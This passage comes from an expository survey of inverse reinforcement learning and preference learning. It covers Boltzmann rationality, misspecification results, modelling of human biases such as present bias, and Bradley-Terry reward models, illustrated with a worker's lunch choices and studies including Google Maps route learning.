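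Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have interpreted the randomness in other ways. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, it is a failure to optimise. In maximum-entropy methods, it is a preference for varied behaviour or reflects the observer's reluctance to assume more than the data require. Rawat and Rust also describe a model by Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay in which it comes from the effort of learning about the options, so a worker may pick the wrong dessert because comparing the desserts is too much trouble.

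The difference matters for an assistant that orders the worker's dessert. In this example, β and σ are 1, fruit is worth 0 and cake is worth 0.85. If the fruit days are errors, the worker's own choices are worth 0.59 a day on average, and an assistant that always orders cake raises this to 0.85. If the fruit days reflect unseen tastes, the worker's choices are worth ln(10/3), or about 1.20 a day, because the worker takes fruit only when it suits them better. Always ordering cake would then lower the average from 1.20 to 0.85. The assistant should therefore overrule the worker only if the fruit days are errors, but the formula, the data and the inferred utilities are identical in both cases.

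Further observation may help a little. If the fruit days mostly follow a large breakfast, a passing taste looks more likely than a mistake, although someone could still argue that a large breakfast makes people choose badly. The accounts also differ slightly over longer sequences of choices, because a person who expects to have new tastes tomorrow has a reason to keep options open today that a person who merely makes mistakes lacks.

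### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues apply the Boltzmann formula to many kinds of behaviour besides explicit choices. They call behaviour a reward-rational choice if one can treat it as an approximately rational choice from some set of options, even if nobody listed them. Treating behaviour this way requires a set of options and a "grounding", which translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the reward function can be applied to it.

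When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have performed it. When a person pushes a moving robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding of a push is the robot's planned path, bent to pass through the new position. When a person can switch a robot off, the options are to do so or to do nothing. The grounding of switching it off is that the robot stops partway along its path and stands still, and the grounding of doing nothing is that it completes the path as planned. If the person switches it off, the robot can therefore infer that standing still was probably better than continuing on its planned path.

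Instructions work in a similar way. A robot that never moves obeys the command "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. If a carpet lies on the shortest way to the door and shows no wear, the people who live there have presumably been walking round it.

Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustment. In the simplest case, a comparison between two items, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which is widely used to train language models.

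When there are several values of β, their ratio affects more than the units of utility. An assistant could treat each of the worker's evening remarks as a choice between wishing for cake and wishing for fruit. Say the worker wishes for fruit on eight evenings out of ten. If lunches and remarks both have a β of 1, the best estimate of Δ is −0.20 and the assistant orders fruit. If the remarks have a β of 0.5, because the worker talks more carelessly than they choose lunch, the estimate is 0.16 and the assistant orders cake. The data can't determine the ratio. The closest fit gives the two values of β opposite signs, which would mean that the worker either wants cake but tends to wish aloud for fruit, or wants fruit but tends to eat cake.

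Jeon and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that the assistant may not know which options a person had. Suppose the canteen had run out of fruit on five of the seven cake days. Then only five days involved a choice, and the worker took fruit on three of them. An assistant that didn't know the fruit had run out would wrongly conclude that the worker prefers cake. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than its designer could have written by hand.

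### Learning from 110 million trips

Route planning is the best-known case where the assumption has worked on a large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) represents the world's roads as a network of about 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. The training trips came from people using the app's navigation. The largest reward function has 360 million parameters and depends on factors such as expected travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit.

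They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route matched for 38.9 per cent of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised the figure to 42.8 per cent, and the learned reward function raised it to 49.6 per cent. This last increase is about seven percentage points, or 16 per cent in relative terms, which is the improvement that Rawat and Rust cite. The gain of 24 per cent is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where the share of exact matches in the test cities rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent.

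The study also directly compares strict and approximate rationality. In nine test cities, with the same simple form of reward function, a method that treats drivers as strictly optimal matched 42.4 per cent of car trips, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned penalties did. Two methods that allow for noise matched 45.2 per cent. The best results came from a mixture, which assumes noisy choices for the next ten steps and the best available route after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan in this way, weighing all the nearby possibilities and approximating the rest. But the mixture beat the next-best learned method by less than half a per cent, so this is only weak evidence about how people plan.

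Driving suits the assumption for several reasons. A driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, so the effects of each action are certain. The app knows the destination, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer the driver's main goal. Drivers have little reason to discount the end of a short trip. Many also know their local roads well and notice when a route is slow. Rawat and Rust give similar reasons for the success of a study of taxi routes in Shanghai. They add that its aim was to match the observed routes, not to predict behaviour under new conditions.

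These matches don't show that drivers choose the routes they would be happiest with. If most drivers overrate motorways, a reward function that predicts their choices accurately will overrate motorways too. Barnes and colleagues say that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. Before training, they also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. This is reasonable for a navigation app, but a loop can be a wrong turn or a detour to look at the sea, and the researchers had to decide that neither should affect the learned rewards.

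An example from Nottingham shows that an inferred reward may not reflect what people value. The map data marked a convenient road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave that stretch a large bonus to cancel the penalty for private roads. This improved the recommendations, but it compensated for a mistake in the map by attributing to drivers a preference they presumably don't have.

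### How much a wrong model costs

Human behaviour never fits the Boltzmann formula exactly, so it matters how far people can depart from it before the inferred utilities become useless. Skalse and Abate (2023) study this mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine a person with a true reward function who behaves according to one rule, and an algorithm that assumes the person follows another. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this function agrees with the true one.

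If the only aim is to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model can be wrong in many ways and still work. Among people who take every action at least occasionally, the algorithm is guaranteed to recover the right optimal policies if and only if they take the best actions most often in every situation. The exact proportions don't matter, so a worker who prefers cake could take it on 51 days in a hundred or on 99, for any mixture of reasons, and the algorithm would still identify cake as the best choice. Skalse and Abate prove that the assumption of strict optimality, by contrast, is not robust to any misspecification.

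Recovering the whole ranking is harder. Suppose the canteen adds yoghurt, and the worker likes cake best, fruit second and yoghurt least. The yoghurt is at the front, so the worker takes cake on 60 per cent of days, yoghurt on 25 per cent and fruit on 15 per cent. The algorithm puts cake first but ranks yoghurt above fruit, so when the cake runs out, the assistant orders yoghurt, the worker's least favourite. For the whole ranking to be right, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β.

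A year later, the same two researchers reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the functions rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and most unrelated pairs are close to 0.5. They prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, such as the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function, even if the observed behaviour differs only very slightly from what the model predicts.

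A nearly indifferent worker shows why. With β at 1, someone who takes cake on 51 per cent of days prefers it by 0.04, and someone who takes it on 49 per cent prefers fruit by 0.04. A shift of two percentage points reverses the ranking, which is the largest error the scale allows. Requiring reward functions to have a certain minimum size does not exclude such cases, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of bonuses and charges that cancel out, like those for joining and leaving a queue, leaving only a tiny difference to guide the choice.

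Such cancelling rewards also explain why a slightly wrong discount factor can cause large errors. Suppose the worker can take fruit at once or queue for cake, and queueing is better by 1. Now add 900 points for joining the queue and subtract 1,000 one step later. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can't distinguish this padded reward function from the original, because 0.90 × 1,000 is exactly 900. If the worker's discount factor is really 0.91, the later penalty counts as 910, and the padded function ranks fruit above cake by 9. A smaller gap between the two discount factors doesn't solve the problem, since larger bonuses and penalties would have the same effect. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

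The same thing happens if the assistant is wrong about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where an agent sometimes slips diagonally. Two reward functions both favour moving right when the floor is slippery, but on a dry floor one favours moving right and the other favours moving left. An observer who is wrong about the floor could choose the opposite of the true reward function without ever noticing the mistake.

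| What the Boltzmann model gets wrong | Is the best policy guaranteed? | Is the whole ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β, if it is positive | Yes | Yes |
| How often people make each error, if the best action is still the most frequent | Yes | No |
| The observed frequencies, by a small amount | No | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The effects of actions | No | No |

These results are compatible because the size of a departure matters less than its direction. A large departure from the Boltzmann formula leaves the best policy unchanged if the best action is still the most frequent one, but a tiny departure that makes another action the most frequent can reverse the answer. The tolerance that Skalse and Abate found in 2023 also depends on knowing the discount factor and the effects of actions exactly, and the same paper shows that an error in either removes the guarantee.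 This matters little for the Google Maps study, because its model of driving had no discounting and no uncertainty about where a turn leads.

The 2024 results concern the worst case. One pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the algorithm would do well on almost all the others. Hardly anyone gets 900 points of pleasure from joining a queue, and an algorithm that prefers simple reward functions would probably never propose such a reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that prior knowledge of this kind can rule out many of the bad cases, but the knowledge has to be correct.

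*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a more hopeful result. It identifies conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and supports this with experiments on simulated and human data. Under these conditions, halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward, so better psychology reliably helps reward inference. Skalse and Abate object that the result requires a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have. The result also often relies on strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the likelihood has one sharp peak, so a small change in the data can't move the peak far. Hong and colleagues leave open whether this condition usually holds.

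Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small error. Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between reward functions, so preferring cake by 0.04 is only 0.08 away from preferring fruit by 0.04. On Skalse and Abate's scale, that distance is the maximum. For a worker who hardly cares about dessert, the numerical measure seems more sensible, because getting the wrong one hardly matters to them. But a patient might also split evenly between two treatments because they can't tell which is better, even though the difference matters enormously to them. In the formula, the worker has a tiny Δ and the patient has a tiny β. Both make the same pattern of choices, so we can't tell from their choices whether a reversed ranking is a trivial error or a serious one.

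Simulations suggest that the danger extends beyond contrived cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that inference was very poor when an algorithm assumed that simulated people were Boltzmann-rational but they were irrational in other ways, as with a short-sighted driver. Knowing the type of irrationality often helped a lot, even without knowing its exact strength, which is a reason to build specific biases into the model of human behaviour.

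### What people do most often

Under Boltzmann rationality, whatever a person does most often counts as what they want. If β is positive, one option has a higher utility than another exactly when the person picks it more often in the same situation. When actions have long-term consequences, the same holds for the total value of each action. Under this assumption, the only conclusion the lunch record can support is that the office worker wants cake and the three fruit days were slips or passing tastes.

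This limits what an assistant can improve. If it treats the randomness as error, it can correct the worker's rarer choices by ordering cake on the three days they would have taken fruit, but it can't discover that the seven cake days were the mistake. That may be acceptable for a daily commute, since drivers tend to abandon a bad route after a few slow mornings. The assumption is much less attractive for habits that people keep up for years while wishing they could stop, because the more firmly someone is stuck in such a habit, the more strongly they appear to want it.

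The canteen manager's test of taking orders in the morning may not expose the problem. The worker might usually order fruit at nine but take cake at the counter. If the reward function is allowed to differ between the two situations, the algorithm infers that the worker wants fruit at nine and cake at noon. In fact, Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that takes every action at least occasionally fits the Boltzmann formula for some reward function.

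The test counts against the model only if the researcher requires cake and fruit to have the same utilities at both times. Under that requirement, letting β vary between morning and noon can't explain the switch, because a positive β can change how reliably the worker picks the better dessert but not which dessert they pick more often. The researcher needs an error that biases the worker toward one dessert, such as temptation from seeing the cake.

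## Building systematic human errors into the model

Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes first, is an error that could push the office worker toward cake. Suppose cake is better than fruit by 2 in taste, which the worker enjoys at once, and worse by 2.3 in health, which comes later. The worker counts anything that comes later at half its value. At the counter, the difference between the desserts is then

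2 − ½ × 2.3 = 2 − 1.15 = 0.85.

With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula turns 0.85 into a 70 per cent chance of cake, which matches the ten-day record. Without the halving, fruit is better by 2.3 − 2 = 0.3. The worker in this model still makes random errors, but the halving raises the chance of cake from 43 to 70 per cent. Given the same ten lunches, an assistant that assumes only random error orders cake every day, while one that assumes present bias orders fruit.

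### What the halving predicts, and what it can't settle

Morning orders can test part of this model. At nine o'clock, taste and health both lie in the future, so the worker halves both. The difference becomes 1 − 1.15 = −0.15, and the chance of cake falls to 46 per cent. If the worker simply had a steady taste for cake, it would stay at 70 per cent. A couple of months of orders would probably be enough to distinguish the two explanations. If the worker ordered fruit on eight mornings out of ten, the same model would still fit, but with larger stakes of about 4.5 in taste and 7.2 in health.

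Morning orders can't support the normative assumption that the halving is an error. A forgetful worker would place the same orders if later health really were worth only 1.15 to them and they imagined the taste of cake at half its strength in the morning.

| | The worker neglects the future | The worker forgets how good cake is |
|---|---|---|
| Taste advantage of cake | 2 | 2 |
| Health cost of cake | 2.3 | 1.15 |
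| Error at the counter | Halves the health cost | None |
| Error in the morning | Halves both | Halves the taste |
| Chance of cake at the counter | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of cake in the morning | 46% | 46% |
| Better dessert | Fruit, by 0.3 | Cake, by 0.85 |

Psychologists have good evidence that people discount the future unevenly, but that doesn't establish which of a person's valuations is right. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. The agent uses hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of present bias, which here gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t). Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit that follows is worth 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is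 worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. Because the agent's valuations change in this way, "a better policy" no longer has a single clear meaning, and the modeller has to choose one.

Skalse and Abate also prove that even an algorithm that knows exactly how such an agent discounts generally can't learn enough from the agent's behaviour to identify the best policy. From the lunches, for example, the algorithm can learn only that the taste advantage minus half the health cost is 0.85. A taste advantage of 1 and a health cost of 0.3 would give the same figure, and cake would then be better by 0.7 even without the halving. In this small example, morning orders would supply the missing number.

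### Temptation and ignorance on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm that infers a person's utilities, beliefs and biases together. Simulated people walk through a small grid of streets with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Each place gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a donut can be delicious at first and disappointing later. The walkers discount utility at delay d by a factor of 1/(1 + k·d), where k is the strength of the bias.

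A naive walker expects to keep ranking the options as they do now. They set off for the cafe by the shortest route, come close to a donut shop and give in. A sophisticated walker with similar preferences foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Neither route makes sense for someone who plans well and feels no temptation.

The algorithm searches a grid of possible utilities, beliefs, bias strengths, noise levels and types of walker. For each combination, it multiplies the probability of the observed route by a prior to get the probability of that explanation. If someone heads for the cafe but ends up with a donut, the algorithm infers that they are either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must prefer the cafe, but only moderately, because with a strong preference they would have walked past the donuts. Beliefs also affect the route, so someone who walks past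 a closed noodle shop and eats at the cafe may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed.

One test used three walks by the same person, who chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that this person prefers the cafe. A version that did not model present bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then put the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them said that the walker preferred the cafe. This agrees with the algorithm, but the reported margin of error is seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations of a single walk and gave temptation the highest rating, but they already knew that the walker had full information and had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for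 the cafe. Without this background, 71 other people more often explained the walks by false beliefs or by a liking for one donut branch over the other. People seem to allow for systematic error when they judge what others want, but their judgements depend heavily on what they already know about the person.

These experiments measure success by agreement with human judges. Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative as a priority for further work. If most people have a mistaken view of temptation, an algorithm that matches their judgements will reproduce the mistake.

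### How an error can reveal what someone wants

One might expect a biased person to be harder to read than a rational one, but *Human irrationality* shows that the opposite can be true. The paper starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)].

In words, the value of being in state s is the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Each bias alters one part of the equation. An optimist overestimates the probabilities T of good outcomes, a loss-averse person gives losses extra weight in the rewards r, and a short-sighted person has a low discount factor γ or plans only a few steps ahead. Boltzmann rationality replaces the maximum with a random choice that favors better actions.

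Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments and gave the reward-learning algorithm the correct model of each. For every kind except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the algorithm inferred rewards more accurately than it could from a perfectly rational person.

In one simulation, for example, an algorithm had to work out which of four reward functions a driver merging into traffic had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same manoeuvre, so the algorithm learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong wish for speed made them overtake by going off the road, while weaker wishes did not. Observing the driver then removed about as much uncertainty as ruling out two of the four candidates. The office worker's bias can be informative in the same way. A rational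 worker who slightly prefers fruit orders it most often at any hour, but a worker who switches to cake at the counter reveals that taste and health favour different options.

This benefit depends on having the right model. When the algorithm wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without noticing a large one further off, and the algorithm would assign a high probability to the small reward being at least nearly as good as the large one. But the algorithm still did better than under Boltzmann rationality when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a low γ for someone who planned only a few steps ahead.

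All these people were simulated. Chan, Critch and Dragan say they did not use real people because experimenters would have to work out people's true rewards, from their behaviour or what they report, before checking the inferred rewards against them. If the experimenters were wrong about the biases affecting either source, they would never find out.

### Missing information, missing skills and unseen plans

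An algorithm that models the right bias can still infer the wrong preferences if the rest of its model is wrong. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe what happens when an algorithm is wrong about what people can do, what they know or what they are planning. If it wrongly treats an action as available to someone, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. If someone walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed, an algorithm that assumes full information may infer that they like walking. An algorithm may also infer that people who keep forgetting their passwords enjoy resetting them.

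Long-term plans cause a subtler problem, because a model can predict nearly all of someone's behaviour and still miss their goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal could do better, but a small flaw elsewhere might bring it below 99 per cent, and selecting for predictive accuracy would then favour the wrong model. The mistake does harm when a shortcut to the goal appears and an assistant, trying to be kind, arranges more of the boring task instead.

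Steinhardt and Evans also work through a case of procrastination. A writer has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to the writer not caring about the paper. When the writer finally does the work, the algorithm treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to its starting point. An algorithm that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the writer not caring.

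Researchers have also modelled limited attention explicitly. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), simulated drivers plan as if only some of the objects on the road existed, much as a driver used to warm weather might overlook ice. The algorithm was given the drivers' rewards and estimated their biases from the routes they took. It estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers usually attend to one that matters, whatever their bias, so the more dangerous bias is harder to detect from ordinary driving.

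### Learning the planner itself

Any list of named biases will be incomplete, and attributing behaviour to the wrong bias can do harm. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who underestimates how long a paper will take and works through the night to finish it. An algorithm that explains this by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and outputs a policy.

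Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring both how a person plans and what their rewards are from behaviour alone, unless one adds assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and also either that the person's rewards are known for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the first case, a neural network learns the planner from the tasks with known rewards, and the algorithm then holds the planner fixed while it infers rewards for the other tasks. In the second, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and the algorithm then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

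The tests used simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards on seven of the squares. There were twelve kinds of people, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without random noise. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect using it.

| What the algorithm assumes | Share of the possible reward |
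|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Same planner throughout, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner throughout, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner throughout, nothing else | 2.6% |

Learning the planner was thus better on average than assuming either standard model, but the network was an imperfect planner. For a person who really was optimal, an exact planning algorithm reached 98.1 per cent, while both learning methods stayed near 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because the exact algorithm did very badly with some of the noisy people and averaged only 71.9 per cent across all twelve kinds of people, well below the learning methods.

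The 2.6 per cent is the most important result for value learning. The version of the algorithm with neither known rewards nor a starting point near optimality inferred rewards that were practically useless. Yet it was the best at predicting what people would do when the maze walls moved. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, against 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimality. A researcher who compared the methods by predictive accuracy alone would have chosen the one that inferred people's rewards least accurately.

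### People who are still finding out

Some errors disappear with practice. A worker may try every dessert in their first weeks at the canteen before settling on one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn from watching someone who is still learning what they like. They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average performance regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify such a learner's best option by assuming that the latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this rule exceeds the learner's own total loss by at most 1.

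Assuming that a person is a no-regret learner doesn't guarantee that an observer can work out how much they like the options they don't choose. A worker who takes cake from the first day and never tries anything else counts as a no-regret learner if cake is the only dessert they like, and also if they like all the desserts equally. The observer can't tell which is true, so they won't know what to order when the cake runs out.

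The observer can learn much more from a learner whose choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern, because the learner still sometimes chooses inferior options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's estimates of the rewards approach the true ones and that the observer knows β. The observer can then infer all the rewards, up to an added constant, from how often the learner has chosen each option. If the learner improves at a typical rate, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of choices. But the result holds only if the learner's errors of judgement fade, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that this leaves out the lasting limits of human rationality.

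A lasting bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who learn from distorted experience. Suppose a remedy works half the time, and a patient mistakes 40 per cent of its failures for successes. The patient then perceives success 70 per cent of the time, as would an unbiased patient whose remedy works that often. If both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their choices follow identical patterns. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which patient is biased, and in simulations, classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time.

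Intervention can help when the bias depends on what the person already believes. In further simulations, Biechy and colleagues made a favoured option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up, while users with confirmation bias explained the failures away and kept choosing it. Telling the two groups apart reliably took 16 to 27 rounds. The test provides no information about users who overlook some successes but never mistake a failure for a success. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

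Whether a remedy worked is a matter of fact, so a patient who gets it wrong has made a mistake by any standard. It is less clear that the worker is mistaken if they experience a mediocre cake as delicious. That pleasure may be exactly what they want from the cake, and correcting their perception would take it away.

### Where the normative assumption goes

An algorithm that learns a person's biases still needs a normative assumption. Shah and colleagues rely partly on the assumption that people are close to optimal, or on tasks whose rewards the algorithm already knows. Some assumptions of this kind are fairly safe. When Shah discussed the work with Filan in 2020, Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. An experimenter could offer tickets now or next week, measure how heavily a person discounts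 the delay, and use the result to interpret that person's choices about dessert. This would still assume that the person discounts tickets and dessert in the same way. Shah and colleagues call that kind of assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

Labels can also supply the normative assumption. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the probability that a bias influenced a person's choice between two answers. The higher the probability, the lower the β for that choice, and the less it affects training. The trained models preferred biased answers less often, even when three quarters of the training choices favoured them. But the language model was sometimes systematically wrong about which answer was the biased one, and Horter and colleagues corrected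 this with 20 labelled examples for each bias. The labels were needed because behaviour alone can't show whether a judgement or its opposite is right.

In many of their examples, logic or statistics determines the right label. People who hear about a politically active woman called Linda often say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. But logic and statistics don't determine whether eating cake is an error. In the 2020 interview, Shah used someone eating cake to illustrate a short-term bias that an algorithm should allow for. Filan objected that one can care about living a long time and still eat some cake: "Sometimes cake's nice." An algorithm that learned from Shah's labels would order the worker more fruit than one that learned from Filan's.

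## Reading utilities from pairwise comparisons

Asking people to compare two options removes some of the guesswork involved in inferring their preferences from everyday choices, such as what they buy for lunch, because the designer knows which options were available. Comparisons also work when there is no correct answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and most readers could say which of the two poems they prefer, even though neither is correct. Turning these judgements into utilities still requires a model of how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model from 1952.

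### From a label to a score

A judge sees two items, A and B, and picks one. The pick is the label. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each item a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The log odds of preferring A, meaning the logarithm of P/(1 − P), then equal r(A) − r(B). This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. If the office worker picks cake in seven comparisons out of ten, cake scores 0.85 above fruit, as before. The model also predicts choices between options that nobody has compared. If fruit scores 0.5 above yoghurt, cake scores 1.35 above yoghurt, and the worker should pick cake over yoghurt 79 per cent of the time.

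To find the scores, an algorithm minimises a loss, which sums the following over all the labels:

loss = −log P(chosen item preferred to rejected item).

If the current scores put A one point above B, the model gives A a 73 per cent chance of being picked. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. The algorithm adjusts the scores slightly to reduce the total loss across all comparisons, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

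For a chatbot, an item is an answer to a particular prompt, and there are too many possible answers to score one at a time. Developers therefore train a neural network, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model, but Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that this method keeps the same link between choices and score differences.

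### Four assumptions in one formula

The formula gives each item a single score, whatever it is compared with, so log odds must add up across comparisons. For example, the log odds of cake over yoghurt must equal the log odds of cake over fruit plus the log odds of fruit over yoghurt.

The loss also assumes that judges' preferences are stable. It treats every label as an independent draw from the same scores, but Lambert notes that people's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row. If several people supply the labels, the loss treats them as one person.

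Equal attention is a less obvious requirement. A one-point gap must produce the same log odds whether the judge can see the difference at a glance or would need an hour with the source documents to find it.

Finally, the procedure assumes that judges apply the standard the designers intended. A judge asked for the more accurate answer may instead pick the longer or more confident one. This is the normative assumption in the procedure, because a model in which judges favor accuracy and one in which they favor length can predict the same labels, so the labels may not show which standard the judges used.

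### Reward so far, or the quality of the decisions

People who train robots and game-playing programs often ask judges to compare short clips of behaviour, and usually assume that a judge tends to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They imagine an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the usual model predicts that judges will choose each clip equally often, although most people would surely prefer the first.

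Knox and colleagues propose that judges respond to the performance regret of a clip, the value that its decisions throw away. When actions have certain effects, this is

regret(clip) = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the most total reward that anyone could collect from a given position onwards. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and now needs two more to get back. If one puts these regrets into the Bradley-Terry formula, the first clip wins 98 per cent of the time.

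The two models can lead to opposite conclusions about what someone wants. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step, changing it from −1 to +1. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so a judge who adds up rewards would give the same labels as before. But an agent that earns a point per step does best by never reaching the goal. The same labels therefore fit both a judge who wants the agent to arrive and one who wants it to wander for ever.

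Gambles cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a bet with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The bet is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. Someone who consistently judges outcomes ranks winning first, doing nothing second and losing last in both cases, so we can't tell from the labels whether the bet was wise. Someone who judges decisions prefers both clips of the agent betting, even the one where it loses, when the prize is 11, and prefers the clip of it doing nothing when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that enough labels based on decisions always identify the best policies.

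The evidence about real judges comes from people who were taught a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and each square of road costs one or two. The final dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57 on new labels, against 0.62 for the usual sum-of-rewards model and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of 57 per cent to the label that people chose, and the sum-of-rewards model gave 54 per cent. The regret model did better, but neither model predicts these judges well.

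The difference mattered most when labels were scarce. With the largest sets of labels, both models led to near-optimal driving. However, the usual model did worse than random driving until the researchers added a second batch of comparisons, which they had collected solely to help it.

In this experiment, Knox and colleagues could check the inferred rewards because the participants had learned the prizes in advance. They also removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, assuming that person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. That is reasonable in a game with announced prizes, but in other settings the same rule would discard people's labels because researchers thought their preferences were wrong.

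Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, report that most work still assumes summed reward, but they also object to the regret model, because a judge who doesn't know the best way to play can't measure how far a clip falls short of it. In their alternative, the judge adds the reward in the clip to a rough guess of how well the same agent will do afterwards. This model also favours the steps towards the goal and requires less of the judge. But the judge must still imagine the agent's future behaviour, and an algorithm that assumes this model will infer different rewards from the same labels.

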